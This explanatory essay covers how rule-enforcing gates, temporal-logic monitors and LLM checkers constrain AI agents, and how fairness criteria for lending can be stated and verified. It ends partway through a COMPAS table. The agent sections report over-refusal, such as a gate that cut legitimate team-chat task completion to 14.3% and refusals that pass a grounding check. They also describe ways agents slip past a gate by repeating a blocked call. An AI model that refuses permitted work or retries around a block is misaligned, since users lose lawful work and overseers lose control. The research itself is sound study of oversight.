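Waymo explained the fault to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was designed to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that release, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of twelve related police citations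 and no collisions.

A changed prediction triggered this behaviour only because the software prioritised making way over staying stopped. Waymo's update, finished on 17 November 2025, reversed that priority. The recall report doesn't describe how the software represents traffic rules. Still, a hard constraint against passing the bus would probably have prevented these violations despite the faulty prediction, since the cars had already begun to yield to the bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

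On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked a worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Because the planner was relying on false information from a person, a hard constraint would not have helped unless the car also needed confirmation from its own cameras before moving. The same applies to a lender's agent that passes difficult files to an employee, because the agent treats the employee's answer as fact.

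The Board added a further incident, on 25 March, to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The inquiry, which is still open, is meant to identify what caused the incidents. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Citations are an incomplete measure, because the first known case of the 2025 fault, which Waymo's own monitoring found, never led to one.

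## How well do such constraints work on language model agents?

A language model agent plans mostly in words. It reads the conversation so far and writes its next step, which a surrounding program carries out. It usually has no separate world model that software could search for violations several steps ahead, so researchers instead check each proposed step against the rules and the history.

### What a tool call shows

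The agent acts through *tools*, functions that the surrounding program runs for it. To approve a loan, the lender's agent might write `approve_loan(application=4711, amount=8000)`. The call has a name and arguments, so software can read it without interpreting prose. A *gate*, a program placed between the agent and its tools, can refuse the call before it runs. The log of calls and results is a trajectory that a monitor can check against a formula.

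A gate of this kind can't stop the agent from saying something illegal, because the agent can give an applicant a made-up deadline without calling a tool. The gate also can't make the agent act. If the agent fails to send a notice of denial, there is no call for the gate to refuse, so the lender also needs a timer.

Software can check a few simple claims in the agent's text. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) includes a rule that every name, file path and number in an answer must appear in some tool result. For the lender, this would catch an interest rate that the agent never looked up. But a refusal also satisfies the rule, because it contains nothing to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the improvement in the larger models came from refusals.

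Even for actions, the tool call alone rarely shows whether a rule allows the action. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted the requirements in the written policies of three simulated companies. The call's arguments were enough to check 14 of the airline's 43 requirements, none of the online shop's 28, and one of the phone company's 50. The others depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

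More than half of the phone company's requirements also specify the order of steps, many of which the customer carries out. For example, the agent must diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and then confirm that the change worked. An agent can skip a step without changing a company record. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows such a procedure only if the checker runs before every action that could be the first to violate it.

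### Warning, blocking and stopping

AgentLTL's rule language combines temporal operators with statements about "every" or "some" value in the trajectory. The lender could require every approval to come after an identity check with the same application number. Without the matching number, a check on one customer could satisfy the rule for another.

Rules written in the language can also permit behavior they were meant to forbid. Elkoussy and Perez give the formula $G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$ for "a citation must eventually follow every search". But their appendix defines the built-in predicates over the whole trajectory rather than a single step, so an agent that cites first and searches afterwards also satisfies the formula.

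Each rule has a weight, and the *compliance score* is the satisfied share of the total:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of the violated rules}}{\text{weight of all rules}}$$

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve procedure templates. The tools do simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from general knowledge. In one template, the agent fetches a list, sends even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and adds up the results with a third. The procedures take 2 to 50 tool calls.

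The models worked under three settings, with 360 runs per model in each. In the first, nothing intervened. In the second, a gate blocked each violating call and warned the agent. In the third, the gate also ended the run after three violations of the same rule. (Rules that only a finished trajectory can settle had to wait until the end.)

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Block, then stop |
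|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning raised the score of five models. Forced termination gave the lowest score for three, since an agent can't correct its mistakes after its run has ended. (The text of the paper says four, but its figures show three.)

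This matters more for some legal rules than for others. The score counts every step that a terminated run never reached, but a lender that stops before an approval hasn't broken the identity rule. However, if the run ends after the lender denies an application but before it sends the notice, stopping can itself cause a violation. Elkoussy and Perez likewise warn that stopping halfway through a transaction can leave records inconsistent.

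Despite its name, "block and warn" lets the agent override a block. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, the gate treats this as deliberate and lets it through, so the rule is not a hard constraint. The models rarely repeated calls this way, but a lender would want the gate to keep blocking the call.

An agent can also score well while seriously breaching the rules, so an auditor who checks only final answers can miss the breach. Without enforcement, Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.909 but satisfied only 62.2% of the rules about the full order of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94.4% of runs but satisfied only 15.3% of those rules.

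Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the compliance score as half of its reward. The other half depended on correct answers and closeness to a reference trajectory. Average compliance on the benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, which is still too low to do without a gate. Correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. On two templates kept out of training, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and correct answers by 38.5. This suggests that the model learned something general about following procedures, although the mixed reward makes it hard to say how much the compliance score contributed.

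### Compiling a written policy

Elkoussy and Perez generated their rules from known correct trajectories, but a company usually has only a written policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a policy into a gate. The compiler splits the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each one. The model must choose from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and name the tools each condition applies to. The model does this five times. Ordinary software repairs or rejects defective proposals, and the compiler then keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.

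A finished rule is either a ban, which blocks a call while a condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until a condition holds. If a fact is missing, a ban lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler favors preconditions for approvals. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. Each decision takes a few microseconds and needs no language model.

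Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with a small open-weight model as the agent. They measured violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, and counted only calls that change a record. Both written policies require the customer to say yes before such a change. It is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several announced changes, so they calculated the violation rate under both readings:

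| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one "yes" per change | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, one "yes" for several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Shop, one "yes" per change | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop, one "yes" for several changes | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The gate helps under either reading, but nearly half of the airline agent's original violations count as violations only under the stricter one. The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353. In the shop, the number of changes hardly fell, so making fewer changes doesn't explain the improvement there.

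Most of the remaining violations come from gaps in the compiled rules. In the shop, 21 of the 40 violations fall under two clauses the compiler never turned into rules. If the hand-written rules also omit a clause, its violations don't appear in these figures.

### Rules that block their own fulfilment

The shop's written policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start, by finding the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up the ID, until the customer was authenticated. No conversation could have got past its first step. The rule contains no logical contradiction, because an agent that does nothing satisfies it. The lender would face the same problem if "check identity before doing anything else" blocked the identity check.

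The compiler catches this defect with a table that lists which tools can make each condition true. It removes those tools from the rule and keeps the rest. Other checks found a rule that required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status, and rules that needed information the blocked tool never receives. A larger commercial model made similar mistakes. One of its rules required airline customers to authenticate, although there was no tool for this, and would have blocked all 14 tools.

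Such defects are common. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. Even with the checks on, two rules that each pass can still block each other.

A rule can also be enforced perfectly but misstate the policy. The phone company's written policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending a request *while* a bill is overdue, the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

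The replay missed a subtler error. The rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on a tool that both changes flights and upgrades cabins, so the gate refused some upgrades that the airline allows. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

### Repairing rules from labelled examples

A company can correct its rules from experience instead of going back to the document. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and 291 trajectories that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The program collects the false alarms and missed cases, finds conditions that distinguish them, and edits the rules to include those conditions. For example, a ban on destructive file operations might gain an exception for temporary files.

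The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe trajectories caught. It rose from 0.698 to 0.980 for agents that run code and from 0.493 to 0.933 for simulated household robots. When Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70% of the tasks and tested them on the rest, the scores were 0.957 for the code agents and 0.842 for the robots.

They didn't test company policies. Their rules judge one event at a time, without temporal operators, so the identity rule would need a stored record of the check. Labels are also an unreliable guide to the law. If the lender's reviewers usually accept late notices, the program will learn to treat late notices as acceptable. Its suggestions could still show a lawyer where a formula may be wrong.

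### Legitimate work refused

A gate can also get in the way of lawful work. Yu and colleagues wrote one-page policies for four simulated workplaces and measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed:

| Workplace | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |

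The first two differences could be chance, since those workplaces have only 20 and 16 tasks. The collapse in team chat happened because the rules let the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named, and chat tasks often involve something the agent finds by reading, such as a link a colleague posted. In banking, the same kind of rule stopped the agent from paying a bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

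The airline's gate had the opposite effect. A forbidden change to a booking usually fails the task anyway, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to do something else. The estimated chance of completing a task in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. In the shop, the gate made no significant difference to task success.

### A language model as the checker

PolicyGuide, a system built by Kang and colleagues, guides the agent through a procedure using a language model, which can read the whole conversation, including parts that no tool records. A language model first turns the written policy into a chart of steps and branches. After each customer message, a checking model finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and gives the agent its next instruction. It also intervenes when the agent tries to change a record too early.

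With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 46.0% to 62.0% for the airline and from 19.3% to 61.4% for the phone company, but barely changed for the shop. Giving the agent the chart without a checker helped much less, and it made the shop results worse.

The phone company's results also show that checking tool calls alone can miss failures. Kang and colleagues counted the runs that both solved the customer's problem and followed the required order of steps. The unaided agent did both in 17.5% of runs, compared with 56.2% for PolicyGuide and 13.1% for an earlier system that also used a language model but checked only proposed changes to records.

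PolicyGuide costs 34 to 56 cents per conversation and makes a conversation more than five times as long. It also does not guarantee compliance. It removes only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately tries again will succeed. If the checker crashes, the conversation continues without it. Kang and colleagues say that PolicyGuide should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

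Language models also make mistakes about plain facts. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 calls that their hand-written rules had judged. It disagreed on 77 when it saw only the clauses those rules cover. In 30 of these cases, the model was wrong according to the records. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, and only three were errors in the hand-written rules. Newer models may do better, but software can compare two times without this risk. A lender could use a language model to guide the conversation and leave the identity rule to a fixed gate.

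### Can recorded tests check a multi-step rule?

A benchmark can test a rule such as "get approval before deleting anything" only if it records approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked three collections of recorded agent behaviour that safety researchers use. They found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 runs in the first, 6 of 483 in the second and 2 of 571 in the third. None of the collections records when anything happened.

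They then replayed the recordings through a monitor with five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment. The recordings almost never included approvals, so the monitor in effect flagged every risky action. In the first collection, it flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. A simple list of forbidden words would have given the same results, so the test is weak evidence about temporal logic.

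The results improved where the recordings held more history. In the banking tasks, a rule against any unapproved payment flagged 44% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues replaced it with a rule against paying anyone who hadn't appeared earlier in the account's records. The new rule flagged 24% of harmless runs and caught 70.0% of harmful ones, down from 79.2%.

Better record-keeping alone won't fix the problem, because in the first collection the user gives one instruction, never speaks again, and so has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, customers speak about seven times per conversation, and in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs they give permission before the agent changes a record. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve facts about each event, including the approval it relies on, the state before and after, and the time,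 which is needed to test the lender's 30-day deadline.

### From company policies to statutes

The rules most likely to carry over concern recorded facts and a definite act. A requirement to check identity before approval has the same form in a handbook as in a statute, and so does a maximum interest rate. A gate could enforce either rule if the compiler translates it correctly.

A company can decide for itself whether one "yes" covers several changes under its own policy, whereas a court decides what a statute means. A company can also rewrite an inconvenient clause, but a lender can't amend Regulation B to suit its agent. The first banking policy that Yu and colleagues wrote required a separate confirmation, which the test tasks gave the user no opportunity to provide. They replaced the clause, and the agent completed more work.

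Statutes are also harder to compile than the airline's policy, which is 167 lines long and was written for an agent with a known set of tools. Even for that policy, the compiler proposed rules from only six of the eight sections. For German motorway driving, Westhofen and colleagues could fully encode fewer than half of the relevant rules by hand, largely because of vague terms. A language model may still produce a formula for a vague term, and the checks in NOMOS won't show whether a court would read the term differently.

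The remaining violations also matter more when the rule is a law. A company might be pleased to reduce violations to 2.6% of changes, but a statute doesn't permit any. Before relying on a compiled statute, a lender should have someone who hasn't seen the compiled rules write a second set from the legal text, and have a lawyer review both. The lawyer is needed because both sets can contain the same misreading, as the airline's cabin upgrades show.

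## Why is a fairness metric harder to state than a ban?

A gate can enforce the identity rule because a single tool call can break it, but no single call breaks a requirement to treat groups of applicants fairly. Someone also has to choose a definition of fairness before that requirement can be stated precisely, and researchers have proposed dozens.

### Five definitions

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, $a$ and $b$, apply to the lender:

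| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the agent approves | 64 | 40 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, and the agent approves | 4 | 10 |
| All approvals | 68 | 50 |

Let $A$ be an applicant's group. $Y = 1$ means that the applicant would repay, and $D = 1$ means that the agent approves.

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates:

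$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

The agent fails, because it approves 68% of group $a$ and 50% of group $b$.

*Equalized odds* requires equal false positive and false negative rates. The agent must approve the same share of each group's good borrowers, and the same share of each group's bad ones:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The agent satisfies equalized odds because, in both groups, it approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The half of this criterion that concerns applicants who would repay is called *equal opportunity*.

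*Calibration within groups* requires a given score $S$ to imply the same repayment rate in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b)$$

If the agent's only "score" is its decision, it fails again. Of the people it approves, 94% would repay in group $a$ and 80% in group $b$. (Because the two groups repay at different rates, no policy could pass all three tests.)

*Individual fairness* requires the agent to treat similar people similarly. In *CertiFair*, two applicants $x$ and $x'$ are similar if each field $i$ of their applications differs by no more than a set amount $\delta_i$, and they must then receive the same decision:

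$$\lvert x_i - x'_i \rvert \le \delta_i \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; D(x) = D(x')$$

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that the decision would not change had the applicant's protected attribute been different. Write $D_{A \leftarrow b}$ for the decision that the same person would have received as a member of group $b$:

$$P(D_{A \leftarrow a}=1 \mid X=x, A=a) = P(D_{A \leftarrow b}=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$$

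To test whether a program would treat a woman differently if she had been born a man, the tester needs a causal model of how sex affects the other fields, because her work history and income might also have been different. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out that if the tester changes only the field for sex, any program that never reads that field passes, even if other fields give the same information. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) describe a related criterion under which sex may influence a hiring decision through a relevant factor, such as a college degree, but not directly.

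### Why no single denial breaks the rule

Suppose a planner must satisfy demographic parity with a tolerance of five percentage points. It could safely prune only a trajectory that no compliant policy could produce, and no such trajectory exists. A policy that denies everybody has no gap in approval rates between groups, and neither does one that approves everybody, so any outcome for a single applicant is consistent with perfect compliance. Pruning some denials would therefore reject plans that a compliant lender could carry out, but without pruning, the planner doesn't enforce the constraint.

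Fairness criteria are hyperproperties, which apply to sets of trajectories rather than single ones. For individual fairness, *CertiFair* reduces the comparison of pairs to an ordinary check on single inputs. It joins two copies of a neural network into one larger network that takes a pair of applicants as its input, one for each copy, and outputs 1 if the decisions differ. A standard verifier can then search for a pair of similar applicants that produces a 1.

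*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) explains that group criteria compare two sets of trajectories, one for each group. Even a complete list of possible trajectories would not show whether a policy meets such a criterion, because the list omits their probabilities. Suppose one policy approves each applicant with probability 0.5, and another approves members of group $a$ with probability 0.9 and members of group $b$ with probability 0.1. Both can approve or deny any applicant, so their possible trajectories are identical, but only the first satisfies demographic parity.

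An agent could try to enforce individual fairness by remembering its past decisions and refusing to deny anyone who resembles an approved applicant. This rule can force it to treat very different applicants alike, because a chain of similar applicants can connect them. If incomes within 500 dollars of each other count as similar, 120 steps connect an income of 20,000 dollars with one of 80,000, and the agent would have to make the same decision for both. A designer can avoid this by counting applicants as similar only if they match in everything except the protected attribute, or by letting the probability of approval change gradually with income. Albarghouthi and colleagues instead allow a small share of exceptions, requiring only that similar people receive the same decision with high probability.

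### What the predicate has to specify

The five-point rule needs details that the identity rule does not, such as which applicants to count and over what period. A complete version might read: "Among people who complete an application for a personal loan between January and March, the approval rates of women and men may differ by at most five percentage points."

A fairness rule must name a population, because approval rates depend on who applies. A lender can change who applies by changing where it advertises, so it matters whether the rule covers applicants or all residents. *Fairness as a Program Property* suggests that a government agency could publish a statistical model of the population, based on census data, that every company would have to test its program against.

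The lender also needs a record of each applicant's group. Even if the scoring model doesn't use sex as an input, an auditor can't compare approval rates for women and men without knowing each applicant's sex.

The tolerance can be a difference or a ratio, and the choice can determine whether two groups' approval rates pass. Rates of 8% and 4% satisfy a five-point limit but fail the "80% rule" from US hiring guidelines, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. Rates of 90% and 80% fail the five-point limit but satisfy the 80% rule.

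The drafter must also decide whether the limit applies to the policy's approval probabilities or to the approval rates the lender records. Suppose a policy approves every applicant with probability one half, and 200 people from each group apply each quarter. The recorded rates would differ by more than five points in roughly 30% of quarters, by chance alone. A longer time window reduces this noise but can hide real differences. If equal numbers apply all year, and women's approval rate is ten points below men's in the first half and ten points above it in the second, the annual gap is zero.

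Equalized odds and calibration also require knowing the true outcomes, but individual fairness doesn't. *Fairify* (2022) describes individual fairness as a worst-case property that software can check without training data or correct labels, because the check only compares decisions with each other.

### The missing outcomes of denied loans

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that checking only the approved applicants gives no guarantee about the rest. Equal opportunity, for example, requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. If the data contain only approved applicants, that share is always 100% in both groups, so the check can't detect a violation.

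Their remedy is to train a model that predicts the missing outcomes. The lender uses real outcomes for people it approved and predicted ones for people it denied, and the resulting error depends on how many people it denied. Take the gap between the shares of each group who would repay, measured as group $b$ minus group $a$. Let $r$ be a group's denial rate, and $\epsilon$ the amount by which the model overestimates repayment among the people denied. Then

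$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_b\,\epsilon_b - r_a\,\epsilon_a).$$

In the example, the true gap is $50 - 80 = -30$ points, and the agent denies half of group $b$. If the model is right about group $a$ but overestimates repayment among group $b$'s denied applicants by ten points, the measured gap is $-25$. The prediction error has hidden five points, which is the whole tolerance. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore split the tolerance in two: the measured gap and the possible error must each stay within half of it. (The limits for equal opportunity are stricter.)

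The lender can't observe the model's error on denied applicants either, but it can estimate that error by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble them. This works only if such people exist. A lender that has never approved anyone with a score below 600 has no cases from which to estimate the error below that score, so the method requires it to approve some doubtful applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues built this into a training algorithm called SELLF and tested it in a simulated lending market with ten credit scores. The target was a gap of at most five points in approval rates among people who would repay. SELLF met the target, while four algorithms without the correction ended with gaps of 30 to 41 points. But SELLF made less money. Lenders started with 1,000 units, and SELLF finished with about 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for a lender that pursued only profit. In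 a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make two groups equally likely to pass an exam, no algorithm came within five points. Even an algorithm with access to every true outcome failed, because the results depended mostly on where the students had started.

### Proving that a program is fair

Once the designer has chosen the criterion and the population, software can try to prove that a decision program complies. Albarghouthi and colleagues built the first such tool, FairSquare. It takes as input the decision program and a *population model*, a short program that generates random applicants.

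In one example, the decision program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college ranking exceeds $-5$. It does not use the applicant's ethnicity. In the population model, minority applicants attend colleges that rank five places lower on average. The fairness criterion requires the minority's hiring rate to be more than 90% of the majority's.

FairSquare combines the two programs into a formula that describes, for instance, every random draw that produces a minority applicant whom the program hires. These draws form a region, and the probability of the event is the region's volume, weighted by how likely each point is. The volume of an irregular region is hard to compute, so FairSquare fills the region with non-overlapping boxes, whose volumes are easy to compute. This gives a lower bound on the probability, and filling the space outside the region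 gives an upper bound. FairSquare adds boxes until the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the ratio is above 90%.

The program failed the criterion. With these figures, it hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority. When Albarghouthi and colleagues changed the program to give experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the new version met the criterion.

This approach was too slow for large neural networks. Bastani and colleagues' tool, VeriFair, draws random applicants from each group, runs the program on them and compares the approval rates. Ordinary error bounds require a sample size fixed in advance, but VeriFair's bounds hold for every sample size at once, so it can keep sampling until the answer is clear. It took 697 seconds on a network with about 16 million parameters, while the largest network in FairSquare's tests had 37 parameters. The user sets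 the maximum probability that VeriFair's answer is wrong, which was one in ten billion in this test. If a policy is exactly at the fairness limit, VeriFair may never stop.

Later tools are faster. In the tests of *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021), VeriFair took 62 times as long on average as the paper's own method, and FairSquare didn't finish on any ordinary feed-forward network. Boetius and colleagues returned to bounds that hold with certainty. Their tool divides the possible applicants into boxes and calculates the range of outputs the network could give for each box. If the network would approve everyone in a box, the tool adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the probability of approval. If it would deny everyone, the tool subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. The tool splits any other box and repeats the calculation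 on the parts. It solved problems in under a minute that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes.

All these proofs hold only for the population model, so a lender whose applicants differ from the model has proved little about its real approval rates.

### One bad pair or a whole population

One pair of similar applicants who receive different decisions is enough to show that a program violates individual fairness. Finding such a pair is NP-hard and can take very long, but anyone can then confirm it by running the program on both applicants. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) proves that one test of whether a classifier ignores protected attributes is coNP-complete. In coNP-complete problems, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no.

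An approval rate has no such shortcut. An application form with 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible sets of answers, and the exact rate depends on all of them and on how common each one is. Boetius and colleagues note that computing such probabilities is #P-hard. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which is generally believed to be much harder than finding one.

These results concern exact answers in the worst case. For a lender that can tolerate a small error, the order of difficulty often reverses. A random sample of a few thousand applicants gives a good estimate of an approval rate, but would almost certainly miss an unfair pair that occurs once in a billion cases.

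Software can bound a network's output over everyone similar to a given person, instead of searching for pairs one at a time. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to correct unfair networks. Its method, PROF, first trains the network to represent similar people alike. It then solves for changes to the final layer that guarantee the same decision for everyone similar to each person in a chosen "repair set". The guarantee covers only those people. On the full datasets, the repair removed about 96% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

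### When decisions change the applicants

A population model describes applicants at one moment, but lending changes them. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by one level after repayment and falls by one after a default. Suppose a lender equalises its approval rates by approving people in group $b$ who have a 40% chance of repaying. On average, each loan changes the borrower's score by $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ levels. The lender satisfies demographic parity today but makes group $b$ less creditworthy. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys several studies in which criteria designed for a single moment failed to produce fairness over time, and sometimes made discrimination worse.

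Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process and compare the policy's expected return for each group. With reward $R_t$ at step $t$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the return for group $g$ is

$$J_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \;\Big|\; A = g\Big],$$

and the policy is fair if $\lvert J_a(\pi) - J_b(\pi) \rvert \le \epsilon$. What this means depends on the reward. If $R_t$ is the lender's profit, the constraint makes both groups equally profitable, which does nothing for the applicants. If $R_t$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, it is a long-run version of demographic parity.

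Valdrighi and colleagues instead limit the gap at every step. Meeting one of these limits does not guarantee meeting the other. Suppose the same people apply for loans every year, and group $b$'s approval rate is always four points lower. The lender passes a five-point test each year, but after ten years group $b$ has received 40 fewer approvals per 100 people. If the lender favours one group by ten points this year and the other by ten points next year, it fails both annual tests, although the two groups' undiscounted totals are equal.

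A constrained Markov decision process suits group fairness better than it suits the identity rule. For the identity rule, limiting the average number of violations still allowed some illegal approvals. A group criterion is itself about averages, so a policy that stays within the limit complies with it, provided the model of the population is right.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) avoids constraints during training by adjusting the agent's rewards and the way its observations change, so that comparable members of different groups look alike to the agent. For example, a bank could override some applicants' credit scores. An ordinary learning algorithm trained on the adjusted rewards should then treat the groups equally. Like most work in this field, the method assumes that the agent can observe everyone's group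 and that nobody changes group during training.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam had the population data, the group records and, for flagged cases, the true outcomes, and its fairness criterion still failed in use. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The model used 15 characteristics, none of them gender, nationality or age. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data. These are the results for the first version (a "positive" here is a flag, which is bad for the applicant):

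| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing to justify it | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one against Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which investigators had found problems with applicants of non-Western nationality and more weight to such cases involving Western applicants. In tests, the gap in false positive share almost disappeared. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed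 equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications from June to August 2023, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged men more often. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those who should be flagged. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

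Lighthouse Reports could partly explain why there were too many flags. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports found no clear reason for the reversed bias, though chance may have contributed because there were so few applications.

The city also hadn't tested for every group. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that the retraining had widened this gap. The city replied that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned before the pilot that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because five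 yes-or-no attributes define 32 groups, which would leave about 50 applications per group in a pilot of this size.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. By the city's own earlier analysis, they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

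## Which fairness definitions cannot hold together?

When two groups have different base rates, a lender cannot satisfy several common fairness criteria at once, whether software or staff make the decisions. Researchers who tried to define fair exams ran into this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. It became widely known in 2016 through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

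### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. The investigative newsroom treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
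| Flagged, as a share of those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, as a share of those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, as a share of those flagged | 63% | 59% |

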